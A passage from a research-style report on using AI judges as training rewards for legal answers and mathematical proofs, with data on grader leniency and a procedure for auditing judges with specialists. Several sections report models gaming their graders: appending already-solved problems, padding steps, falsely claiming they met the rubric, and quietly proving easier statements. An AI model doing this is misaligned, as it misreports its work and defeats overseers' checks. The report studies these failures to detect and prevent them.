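|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% | 91.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 79.3% |

Without a reference answer, even the best judge chose the worse response in about one pair in eight. Writing tasks were harder than knowledge questions, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 82.7% on writing and 91.8% on knowledge. Asking judges to write their own rubrics first did not consistently help, and it cut Kimi-K2.5's accuracy to 71.8%.

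These figures may overstate how well the judges perform. The benchmark includes only pairs where the students agreed with the automatic scores, which removes many debatable cases. The better answers were also about a third longer on average, so a judge could often pick the right one just by favouring length.

A reference answer improved the judge's accuracy more than specialised training did. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 39,000 legal pairs labelled by GPT-5.2. Accuracy rose from 75.7% to 79.0% when the model wrote out its judgment, but fell to 73.0% when it produced only a score. Giving the untrained model a reference answer raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

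Ten judges also chose the best of four answers from a small model. Judges that ranked higher on the benchmark generally chose better answers, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The best judge raised the average score on two other legal tests from 51.0 to 54.3. This suggests the benchmark is useful for choosing a judge, at least under the light optimization pressure of picking from four answers.

A separate benchmark with the same name includes questions that the available documents can't answer. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) starts from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Some versions remove the passage containing the answer, so the right response is to decline. Sahoo and Shenk's other proposal, a penalty for giving no answer, would apply to that correct response unless it made an exception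 for missing evidence.

Franzone and colleagues found that length can interfere with learning this distinction. Refusals tend to be short, so a reward model trained on such pairs may learn to score responses by length instead of by the evidence. The model they tested, Ministral-8B, chose the preferred response 59.3% of the time before training and 61.9% after training on the original legal pairs. After training on responses rewritten to have similar lengths, it chose the preferred response 81.8% of the time. AI judges supplied the labels, and the researchers say legal experts still need to check them.

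On a set of yes-or-no questions about US housing law, the same untrained Ministral-8B nearly always preferred "Yes". It was right on every question whose answer was yes and on 0.3% of those whose answer was no. Its overall accuracy of 54.2% is close to what guessing would give, so the average hides this bias. Using the model's preferences as a training reward would push a policy towards always answering yes.

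An AI judge can also miss an error serious enough to fail the whole answer. *SoK*, a survey of legal grading (Nagl, 2026), describes a Polish study in which an AI judge marked three model-written judgments from an exam for the public-procurement appeals board. Although it had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, the AI judge gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The official committee gave them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Three judgments are too few to estimate an error rate, but the two scores differed by at least 48 points on each.

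Rubrics can also fail when lawyers apply them. In another study that Nagl reports, attorneys graded answers that a model had been prompted to write at three quality levels. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order when they compared answers directly, but only 0.15 when they scored them with rubrics. The intended levels may not match real differences in quality, but the result suggests that the rubrics missed much of what the attorneys noticed.

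### What legal reviewers have checked

There is no known published review by practising lawyers of a legal model trained on an AI judge's rewards, though law firms or companies that sell legal AI may have reviewed such models privately. The closest is Hu and colleagues' comparison of their final model's reasoning with that of other models. An AI judge, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, supplied two of the extra rewards in the final model's main training, one for formal style and one for whether the cited statutes supported the conclusion.

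Gemini-3-Pro-Preview also evaluated the results, so some of the gain may reflect adaptation to this judge. It rated the trained model's reasoning more helpful than that of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 in 70.2% of cases and more factually correct in 64.5%. For the original Qwen3-8B, the figures were 18.4% and 16.5%.

To check Gemini's evaluations, three annotators with formal legal training compared 500 pairs of reasoning without knowing which model had written each one. Half the pairs matched the trained model's reasoning with DeepSeek-R1's, and half with that of the original Qwen3-8B. Gemini's verdict of win, tie or loss agreed with the annotators' combined verdict 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.756.

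The annotators agreed with each other less than the Korean lawyers did. At least two of the three chose the same verdict in 96% of cases, but choosing at random among three options would produce this 78% of the time. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.615, slightly below the 0.67 that Lee and colleagues cite as the usual minimum. The paper reports how often Gemini matched the annotators, but not how often the annotators preferred the trained model.

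## Mathematical proofs trained against an AI grader

A legal memo with one bad argument may still help a client, but a single invalid step can void a whole proof. The flawed proof may look almost the same as a valid one, because it can use the same vocabulary, follow the same plan and reach a true conclusion. Suppose an exercise asks for a proof that the product of any four consecutive positive whole numbers is divisible by 24, and a model writes this:

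> Among four consecutive numbers, at least one is divisible by 2, at least one by 3 and exactly one by 4. Their product is therefore divisible by 2, 3 and 4. Since 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the product is divisible by 24.

Every statement here is true, including the conclusion, but the last inference is invalid. For example, 12 is divisible by 2, 3 and 4 but not by 24. A valid proof has to show that two of the four numbers are even and that one of those is a multiple of 4, so their product is divisible by 8.

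Suppose the marking scheme awards 2 points for the factor of 3, 4 for the factor of 8 and 1 for combining them. A strict grader gives this proof 2 out of 7, but a lenient one might take "divisible by 2 and by 4" to mean "divisible by 8" and give it 7. The judges in the medical runs made the same kind of mistake when they counted implied content as stated. Here the flawed proof gets the same reward as a valid one, so training does not favour the valid one.

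### How often graders accept flawed proofs

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) measured this leniency in *QEDBENCH*, using 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Five models wrote proofs, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours scoring those in their own fields from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass. Seven AI judges, including the three below, scored the same proofs. The last column follows from the other two and the experts' pass rate.

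| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Share of passes that experts reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 27% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is closest to the experts', but it passes 40% of the flawed proofs and fails 12% of the sound ones. These errors largely cancel in the overall pass rate, but in training each one would still give a proof the wrong reward.

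The leniency also varies by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs an average of 0.36 higher than the experts did. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored them 0.14 lower, which the paper attributes to the model penalizing proofs for omitting routine steps that experts didn't require. GRPO compares only proofs of the same problem, which reduces the effect of these differences on training.

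Gonzalez and colleagues also found signs that appearance affects the score. Experts marked down proofs that were irrelevant or relied on false premises, while AI judges often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure. Two of the judges tended to give higher scores to proofs with more LaTeX, the code that typesets formulas. The correlations were weak (about 0.16), but a model in training can add formulas more easily than it can fix a flawed argument.

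These judges date from 2025. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 888 AI-written proofs. Experts with PhD-level training had marked each proof as valid or invalid and located the errors.

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% |
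| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% |

GPT-OSS-120B was the strong training judge in the medical runs, so a judge that works fairly well on medical criteria may be a poor choice for proofs. The rates are probably worse than on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept plausible proofs on which a smaller model had given conflicting verdicts. The stricter graders also rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs, so switching to one of them from a lenient grader would replace some over-credit with under-credit.

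A grader can correctly reject a proof without finding the error. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but the figure fell to 55.1% when its explanation also had to match the experts' analysis.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) tested graders on errors that people had planted. They produced 48 solutions by starting from reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad and adding mistakes that should lose a known number of points, such as an unjustified use of a lemma. Two expert annotators agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.76 (a version of kappa for ordered scores that penalizes large disagreements more). Under ordinary prompting, no model reached 0.70 against the human grades, even with the reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, the best score was 0.53.

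On the 7-point scale, Kimi-K2.5 scored proofs too high by an average of 2.2 points, Qwen3.5-27B by 1.7 and Gemini 3 Pro by 1.4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored them too low by 0.7, so leniency is common but not universal. The errors were in otherwise expert solutions, which may have made them harder to notice than a policy's own mistakes. The sample was also small, at six problems.

Ospanov and colleagues reduced the errors by having the model argue for every grade from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly judge which argument was fairest. For Gemini 3 Pro, this raised the weighted kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut the average excess to 0.3 points. But the method needs many model calls per proof and a reference solution, which limits its use as a training reward.

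### How DeepSeek trained its own judge

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on expert grades, then used it to reward a policy. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and revise proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete, rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound one with small errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw.

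The judge, which the paper calls the verifier, learned to predict these scores. For each proof, it listed the problems it found and gave its own score, s′. Its reward was

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

Here s is the expert's score, and R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. Predicting 0.5 for a proof that the expert scored 0 therefore earns a reward of 0.5.

This reward depends on the judge's score but not on the problems the judge lists. Suppose the expert gave the proof about divisibility by 24 a score of 0. A judge that also gives it 0 gets full reward, even if its only complaint is the false claim that four consecutive numbers might not include a multiple of 3. The judge can therefore learn which proofs tend to be bad without learning to find their errors.

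To close the loophole, experts graded the judge's critiques on the same scale of 0, 0.5 and 1. The researchers used those grades to train a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the problems in a critique exist and justify the score. They then added its grade, R_meta, to the judge's reward:

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

The judge can now lose its whole reward for inventing a flaw. On validation proofs, the average quality of its critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. But the meta-verifier supplied both these quality grades and the training reward, so the rise does not show how much better experts would find the critiques.

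### Rewarding the proof and the self-assessment

The trained judge then supplied the reward for the policy that writes proofs. Shao and colleagues noticed that when they asked a model to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the judge easily found flaws. They therefore made the policy end each proof with a critique and a score of its own, and rewarded both parts:

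R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Y is the judge's score for the proof. R_Z is (1 − |own score − judge's score|) multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade for the self-critique. The table shows the reward for a few cases, assuming the meta-verifier gives full marks whenever the two scores match.

| Proof | Judge's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
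| Fatal flaw, judge finds it | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw, judge finds it | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Fatal flaw, judge misses it | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatal flaw, judge misses it | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

The policy gets a higher reward for reporting a flaw in its proof if the judge also detects the flaw, and for calling the proof correct if the judge misses it. The formula therefore encourages honest self-assessment only as far as the judge is accurate, and otherwise trains the policy to predict the judge's mistakes.

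As the policy improved, it wrote proofs with subtler errors, and the researchers used these to retrain the judge. At first experts labelled the new proofs, with the judge's critiques as a guide. Later an automatic procedure did so:

1. The judge writes several independent critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each critique that reports a problem several times, and a majority of those checks has to confirm it.
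3. If enough confirmed critiques give the lowest score found, that score becomes the label.
4. If no critique reports a genuine problem, the label is 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

This makes the judge stricter about flaws that it finds only some of the time. But if every critique misses a flaw, the proof gets a label of 1 and the next judge learns to accept it. In the last two rounds of training, the procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no figure.

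### What experts thought of the finished proofs

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each proof. It then revised the highest-scoring proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 critiques. Mathematical experts graded the best proof for each problem and gave the model credit for five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, the model solved four of six problems and earned partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

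This is good evidence that a policy trained on an AI judge's rewards can produce work that satisfies experts. The search also tested the checker hard, because picking the highest-scoring of many proofs favours proofs whose errors the checker misses. Even so, the problems that experts marked as fully solved had proofs that passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the model usually identified the real gaps itself.

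The evidence covers the best result of a very large search on 24 competition problems. Experts did not grade a sample of ordinary proofs from the start and end of training, so the results don't show how often the judge gave false credit during training. The model scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on single attempts at easier problems, but DeepSeek's own judge graded those attempts.

### Choosing a cheap grader for QED-Nano

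*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from *QEDBENCH*, used a much cheaper reward to train a model with 4 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Pro wrote marking schemes for about 5,000 olympiad-style problems. Each scheme awards up to 7 points for intermediate results, lists claims that earn nothing, and specifies when to deduct points. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, graded proofs against these schemes during training. The training used GRPO with 16 proofs per problem and no KL penalty.

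They chose the grader with a measure designed for GRPO. For each proof, they calculated the GRPO advantage without dividing by the standard deviation, which leaves the score minus the average for that problem. They then averaged the absolute difference between the grader's advantages and the reference grader's. This invented example, in points out of 7, compares two graders with a human:

| | Human | Grader A | Grader B |
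|---|---|---|---|
| Proof 1 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Proof 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Proof 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Proof 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Average error in score | – | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Average error in advantage | – | 0.0 | 1.5 |

Grader A is the better judge for training, even though it gives every proof 2 points too many, because its advantages match the human's exactly. Grader B ranks a worthless proof second, but it would have the higher ordinary agreement rate because it gets three scores right.

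The scale also stops at 7, so Grader A could not give 2 extra points to a proof that deserved 6. Uniform leniency therefore hides the differences between nearly correct and fully correct proofs. These differences matter most late in training.

Qu and colleagues used two sets of reference grades. The first was human grades for 438 solutions to 22 competition problems. On these, GPT-OSS-20B's average error in advantage ranged from 1.21 to 1.57 points depending on the prompt, and was lowest when the prompt told it to follow the marking scheme strictly. The second was Gemini 3 Pro's grades for proofs of 60 training problems. On these, GPT-OSS-20B's error was 1.19 and the larger GPT-OSS-120B's was 1.16, so they chose the smaller model. The human grades therefore informed the choice of prompt, but the choice of grader was based on agreement with another AI judge. Adding a reference proof slightly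 increased the error.

The next table gives average scores in percent. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro graded the two proof tests, and reinforcement learning clearly raised the score on only one of them. The 10-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench is more convincing because its final answers can be checked. A policy that had only learned to get high scores from a lenient grader would be unlikely to get more answers right.

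### What a person found in QED-Nano's proofs

One experienced member of the team reviewed proofs of 14 problems, including all six from IMO 2025, and compared the marks with Gemini 3 Pro's. The marks mostly agreed, though Gemini's were sometimes slightly higher. The paper reports no clear evidence of reward hacking.

The largest disagreement was over a long calculation offered as a proof for an IMO geometry problem. Gemini gave it 7 and the reviewer gave it 0. The proof defines D as a quantity, later treats D² as that same quantity, and skips major steps of algebra. Qu and colleagues do not consider this deliberate exploitation, because other models tried similar approaches. But training can reward such proofs whether or not the model intends to deceive, since a grader may be unable to follow a long calculation. The reviewer also found another geometry proof hard to follow, and so accepted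 the AI judge's verdict on it.

Some of the excess credit came from rubric gaps, where the marking scheme itself was too lenient. On another IMO problem, the proof reached the wrong answer and the reviewer would have given it no credit, but Gemini gave it some by applying the scheme correctly.

The review offers limited reassurance about the training reward, because GPT-OSS-20B supplied that reward and the reviewer compared marks only with Gemini 3 Pro's. A policy might have learned to exploit weaknesses of the smaller model that Gemini does not share. Gemini was also lenient on the planted errors, which is another reason for caution about the proof scores.

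### What training a grader changes

DeepSeek's approach assumes that training can make a judge better at finding errors, but training can also just make the judge stricter. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin et al., 2025) examined this by training Qwen3-30B-A3B as a judge on about 3,000 proofs that people had marked as correct or incorrect. The judge was rewarded when its verdict matched the human one.

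The tests used 204 proofs from recent olympiads and solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of those solutions reached the right answer. Each verdict in the table is the majority of five attempts.

| Judge | Accepted proofs that are valid | Valid proofs accepted | Accepted solutions with the right answer | Right-answer solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, untrained | 22.9% | 100.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
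| Ordinary prompt, trained | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| Stricter prompt, untrained | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |

Training the judge more than doubled the share of its accepted proofs that were valid. On the numerical problems, the trained judge accepted far fewer solutions, but those it accepted were hardly more likely to be right. Changing only the prompt had a very similar effect. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that training mainly recalibrates the judge, perhaps by making it notice missing justifications, and does little to improve its understanding of the mathematics. The numerical test is imperfect because a judge may properly reject a right answer with bad reasoning, but that would not explain why the judge still accepted so many wrong answers.

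On one common test set, a rule that required no understanding of mathematics graded proofs correctly 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It predicted that a proof was right only if the proof contained a row of three dashes and the problem did not contain the word "triangle". The rule worked because models were bad at geometry and the models that wrote the best proofs happened to separate sections with dashes. A judge trained on such data could learn to reward the dashes, and a policy trained on that judge's rewards could learn to write them.

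The planted-error study supports the same conclusion. After Ospanov and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on proofs with errors planted by a model, the average excess in its grades fell from 3.2 points to 0.3. Its weighted kappa rose from 0.02 to only 0.35, so it had mostly lost its leniency but was still not a reliable grader.

More varied training data may help. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges on 20,904 examples with verdicts from three AI models. People checked samples of the labels before training. The largest judge's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 proofs labelled by people. Overall accuracy doesn't show how much of the gain came from finding errors and how much from being stricter.

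Yang and colleagues also found that GRPO's treatment of length can make a judge more lenient. Early in training, their judges tended to accept proofs, and accepting a proof took fewer words than explaining an error. Standard GRPO gives each response about the same total weight whatever its length, so each word of a short response has more influence on training. Short, superficial acceptances that happened to be right were therefore strongly reinforced. Giving every word equal weight produced long, repetitive responses, so the researchers mixed the two weightings. They also did not reward correct verdicts with garbled or looping reasoning, because doing so had sometimes caused training to collapse within 5 to 10 steps of the first signs.

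Another approach is to run a judge several times and accept a proof only if every run accepts it. Kong and colleagues do this with eight runs of a judge trained on about 2,000 expert annotations. If the runs were independent and each had a 30% chance of finding a certain flaw, the flawed proof would pass all eight only 6% of the time. But if each run had a 5% chance of rejecting a particular valid proof, that proof would fail at least one run 34% of the time. Repetition does not help with a flaw that the judge never finds, and it can mean that unusual valid proofs are rarely rewarded.

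### Models that exploit their graders

In *ScalePRM* (2025), a policy working on mathematics problems with final answers learned to add an unrelated, already solved problem to the end of its solution. The judge graded the added problem and gave full marks, while the policy's accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. Rules such as allowing only one final answer, with nothing after it, blocked this exploit. When part of the reward depended on the share of correct steps, the policy split simple operations into many tiny steps, the same dilution as in the legal citation experiment.

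*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that when a policy was trained against an AI judge, its reward rose while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. In some cases the judge repeated the policy's steps and accepted unjustified claims. A proof grader that follows an argument line by line without testing it would have the same weakness.

A policy can also praise its own work. In *OPD Before RL*, the policy increasingly claimed that its responses met the rubric even when they left out the derivation or explanation that the task asked for, and the judge could still give them high scores. The researchers regraded the responses with a prompt that told the judge to give no credit for such claims and to quote supporting text for each content criterion. The training prompts came from RubricHub and were not limited to proofs, but a policy could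 easily make the same kind of claim about an incomplete proof.

Some developers guard against exploits in advance. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, used DeepSeekMath-V2 as the training judge for a 30-billion-parameter model. They warn that grading whole proofs is more vulnerable to the judge's quirks than checking answers. Before grading, they replace responses that contain severe repetition or stray formatting markers with a safe default answer. This filter would not catch a well-written false proof.

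A model can also exploit a grader by proving an easier statement than the one it was given. *QED* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for open problems, reports that models sometimes changed a quantifier, strengthened an assumption or proved only a special case, then presented the result as the original theorem. This happened without any training on the grader's verdicts. Training with a judge that overlooked such changes would give a model an incentive to make them more often. Every step of such a proof may be valid, so even a perfect check of the reasoning could miss the substitution.

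### What formal checking removes and what it leaves

With Lean and similar programs, no one needs to judge the steps of a proof. The proof about divisibility by 24 would fail because divisibility by 2, 3 and 4 does not imply divisibility by 24. Confident wording and polished formatting would not change the result. If a correctly set-up checker accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the assumptions.

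The formal statement may still not mean what the author intended. Take the theorem that for every number there is a larger prime. A careless translation might say only that some number has a larger prime, which is true simply because 3 is prime and larger than 2. A statement can also include contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows. Lean would correctly accept a proof of either statement, and a model rewarded only for proofs that Lean accepts would receive the full reward.

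*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) found that some official formal statements in standard benchmarks did not match the original problems and might be impossible to prove. Its developers replaced them with new translations. They run Lean on submitted proofs and also check that each proof still addresses the given theorem, to stop the model from altering its goal.

When a model translates a problem into Lean, the same project uses Lean to check the syntax and an AI judge to decide whether the meaning is unchanged. The result therefore still depends partly on an AI judge, but comparing two short statements is easier than following a long argument, and a mathematician could quickly check a sample of the translations. However, if a policy also earns rewards for its translations, it may learn to write statements that look faithful to the judge but are easier to prove than the originals.

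Some mathematical tasks allow a program to check the result without a formal proof. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), the model must produce a counterexample to a theorem, and a program written for that theorem tests it. One of the paper's authors, who has graduate-level training, independently judged 177 outputs and found that 99 of the 101 accepted by the programs were valid and 74 of the 76 rejected were invalid. About 2% of accepted outputs were therefore wrong, compared with about 17% for GPT-5.2 Pro on university proofs. The tasks differ, and the method works only for theorems with a suitable object to test, but the audit found no sign that the model had learned to exploit the programs.

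## Auditing a reward judge with a panel of specialists

One person could audit the counterexample programs because each output was either valid or not. Medical answers and legal memos take more work because each must be judged on many criteria, and competent specialists disagree about some of them. In a specialist audit, people qualified in the field label a sample of outputs, and the auditor compares their labels with the judge's verdicts. If the judge will supply rewards, the sample must also include the kind of answer that training produces.

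### The procedure

1. Draw answers that the policy wrote to its training prompts at several points in training, including the latest. Keep more than one answer to each prompt.
2. Remove the model's name, the training step, the reward and the judge's verdicts, then shuffle the answers.
3. Have at least two specialists label each selected criterion as met or unmet, without consulting each other. Let them mark criteria they can't judge and note anything serious that the rubric leaves out.
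4. Have them discuss the criteria they disagree on, or ask a third specialist to decide. Keep the original labels.
5. Compare the settled labels with the judge's verdicts.
6. Decide whether the judge may supply rewards, using rules fixed before anyone has seen the results.

Hiding the judge's verdict matters because a specialist who knows that the judge passed a criterion may look for reasons to agree. The specialists' original labels show how often they agree with each other, and that rate is the natural standard for the judge.

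The notes in step 3 can reveal faults in the rubric. The prompt that generated rubrics for *HuatuoGPT-3* includes a sample rubric about a skin ulcer caused by a parasite. One item takes 8 points off an answer for saying that confirming the diagnosis is crucial, which looks like a sign error. A judge that applied this item perfectly would penalise good advice, and the labels would show no disagreement.

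For a proof, the specialists can give the whole argument one label and point to the first invalid step. DeepSeek's experts similarly scored whole proofs to train the judge for DeepSeekMath-V2.

### Which outputs to include

Answers from late in training can look very different from early ones. In one *InfiMed-ORBIT* run, the average answer grew from about 560 tokens at step 50 to 2,288 at the end. Specialists who audited only the short answers would learn little about how the judge scores the long ones. The audit sample also needs some early answers, because training may have eliminated good answers that the judge scores too low.

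The audit sample also needs enough criteria that the judge credited. If the judge credits 12% of criteria, an auditor who picks verdicts at random has to collect 3,200 labels to get 384 on credited criteria. Sampling credited criteria directly avoids this but overrepresents them, so the auditor then has to weight the results to estimate agreement over all verdicts.

For criteria that describe bad behaviour, the auditor should instead sample the cases where the judge found nothing wrong. If a rubric takes off 8 points for a dangerous dose, the judge inflates the reward by failing to notice the dose.

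### What to measure

The first measure is the over-credit rate among credited items:

over-credit rate = credits that the specialists reject / all credits that the judge gave

As in the medical runs, this rate can be high even when overall agreement is good. In the next table, two hypothetical judges each grade 1,000 criteria, 100 of which the specialists consider met.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
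| Credited, and specialists agree | 80 | 45 |
| Credited, but specialists reject | 40 | 5 |
| Not credited, but specialists accept | 20 | 55 |
| Not credited, and specialists agree | 860 | 895 |
| **Overall agreement** | **94%** | **94%** |
| **Over-credit rate** | **33%** | **10%** |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **0.69** | **0.57** |

Both judges agree with the specialists on 94% of verdicts, but the specialists rejected a third of the answers that judge A credited. Even a judge that never gave credit would agree with them on 90%.

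Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of easy agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the judge and the specialists each gave as many credits as they actually did, but at random. For judge A it is 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.804, which gives a kappa of (0.94 − 0.804) / 0.196 = 0.69. Kappa is higher for A than for B because it treats a missed credit and a false credit as equally bad, so it can't replace the over-credit rate. B's failure to credit 55 of the 100 criteria that specialists accept is also a serious fault, so an audit should report under-credit as well.

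Kappa is better than accuracy at exposing a judge that gives nearly everything the same score. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called PrecepTron on physicians' scores. When they left out a step that balanced high and low scores in the training data, accuracy on consultation notes stayed about the same, but kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51 because the judge drifted toward the most common scores. Using such a judge in GRPO would produce many groups with tied scores.

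The third measure is how often the judge and the specialists agree on which of two answers to the same prompt is better, since GRPO uses only the differences within a group. Suppose the judge gives four answers 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.40, and the specialists would swap the middle two. The judge then agrees with the specialists on five of the six possible pairs, or 83%. Guessing would get 50%. The QED-Nano team's comparison of advantages serves the same purpose but also accounts for the size of the differences.

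The auditor can get the specialists' ranking of answers by adding up their labels for each criterion, weighted as in the rubric, or by asking which whole answer they would rather give the patient or client. Only the second method can reveal gaps in the rubric, and *InfiMed-ORBIT* shows why it is worth using. Its largest run raised the policy's total score on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations, from 7.0 to 37.3, but the communication quality score fell from 57.5 to 42.1.

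### How many labels it takes

Suppose the auditor expects an over-credit rate of about 10% and wants to estimate it to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the labels were independent, the number needed would be

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² = 3.84 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03² ≈ 384

Here p is the expected rate and d is the margin. But labels from one answer are not independent. If the judge misreads a long, confident answer, it may wrongly credit several criteria at once. The usual correction multiplies n by

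1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of labelled criteria per answer and r is the correlation between errors in the same answer. With 11 credited criteria per answer and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3. The audit then needs about 1,150 labels, which means 105 answers. If two specialists each spend a minute on every label, they need about 38 hours between them.

Labelling fewer criteria per answer reduces the number of labels needed. With three per answer, the factor drops to 1.4, and about 540 labels from 180 answers give the same precision. The specialists have to read more answers, though, so their time falls by less than the number of labels.

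An audit that finds no errors in 150 independent labels still leaves over-credit rates up to about 2% plausible, because if the true rate were 2%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. If those 150 labels came from only 14 answers with the same correlation as before, they would be equivalent to roughly 50 independent ones, and the limit would rise to about 6%.

Comparing pairs of answers takes fewer judgments but more reading. To estimate an agreement rate of 80% to within 5 percentage points, the specialists need to compare about 246 pairs, each from a different prompt. With one label per proof, estimating over-credit takes 384 proofs that the judge accepted, and more if several are for the same problem.

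### Audits that researchers have carried out

Published medical audits differ in what they checked. In *NPCBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the judges for a benchmark on nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer that starts behind the nose. They ran a targeted audit and then an expanded one. The table compares both audits with those for HealthBench, *InfiMed-ORBIT*, *HuatuoGPT-3* and PrecepTron.

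| Audit | Physicians' labels | Judge checked | Agreement | What the judge was for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | about 60,000 | GPT-4.1 | macro-F1 0.71 | Scoring the benchmark |
| *InfiMed-ORBIT* | 681 | GPT-OSS-120B | 79.6%, kappa 0.58 | Comparing models during development |
| *HuatuoGPT-3* | 200 | Its own 8B grader | kappa 0.62 | Supplying rewards |
| *HuatuoGPT-3* | the same 200 | GPT-4.1 | kappa 0.72 | Scoring the benchmark |
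| NPCBench, targeted | 548 | GPT-OSS-120B | 81.4%, kappa 0.61 | Scoring the benchmark |
| NPCBench, expanded | 1,013 | GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5%, kappa 0.39 | Scoring the benchmark |
| PrecepTron | 9,217 scores, some used for training | PrecepTron | 61% and 92% on two of five tasks | Scoring published studies |

Only one of these judges, the small grader for *HuatuoGPT-3*, supplied rewards. *CLR-voyance* also had physicians check the judge it trained against.

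HealthBench has by far the most labels. It measured how well GPT-4.1 and individual physicians each matched other physicians' judgments. GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes, and HealthBench adopted it as the grader. The comparison covers only the 34 consensus criteria, not the roughly 48,000 that physicians wrote for individual conversations. The answers also came from ordinary models, so the result doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 would grade a policy trained on its verdicts.

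The *HuatuoGPT-3* audit checked the right judge on the right kind of output, answers from the trained model, but it was small. If the doctors considered about half the criteria met, a kappa of 0.62 means the grader disagreed with them on about 38 of the 200 verdicts. The paper doesn't report how many of those were false credits. If 19 of 100 credits were false, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way, even before correcting for verdicts that came from the same answer.

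The grader was trained on GPT-4.1's labels, so the two may make the same mistakes. The researchers kept the cheaper grader for training and used GPT-4.1 for the benchmark. They also regraded the model with GPT-5 Chat, and its gain over Qwen3-8B was 21 to 23 points with all three graders. The gain was therefore not specific to one grader, but the researchers say these checks do not replace expert evaluation.

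The researchers also had a senior medical student check 130 of the question-and-rubric pairs, and four failed. With a sample that size, the true failure rate could be nearly 8%.

### How the choice of cases changes the result

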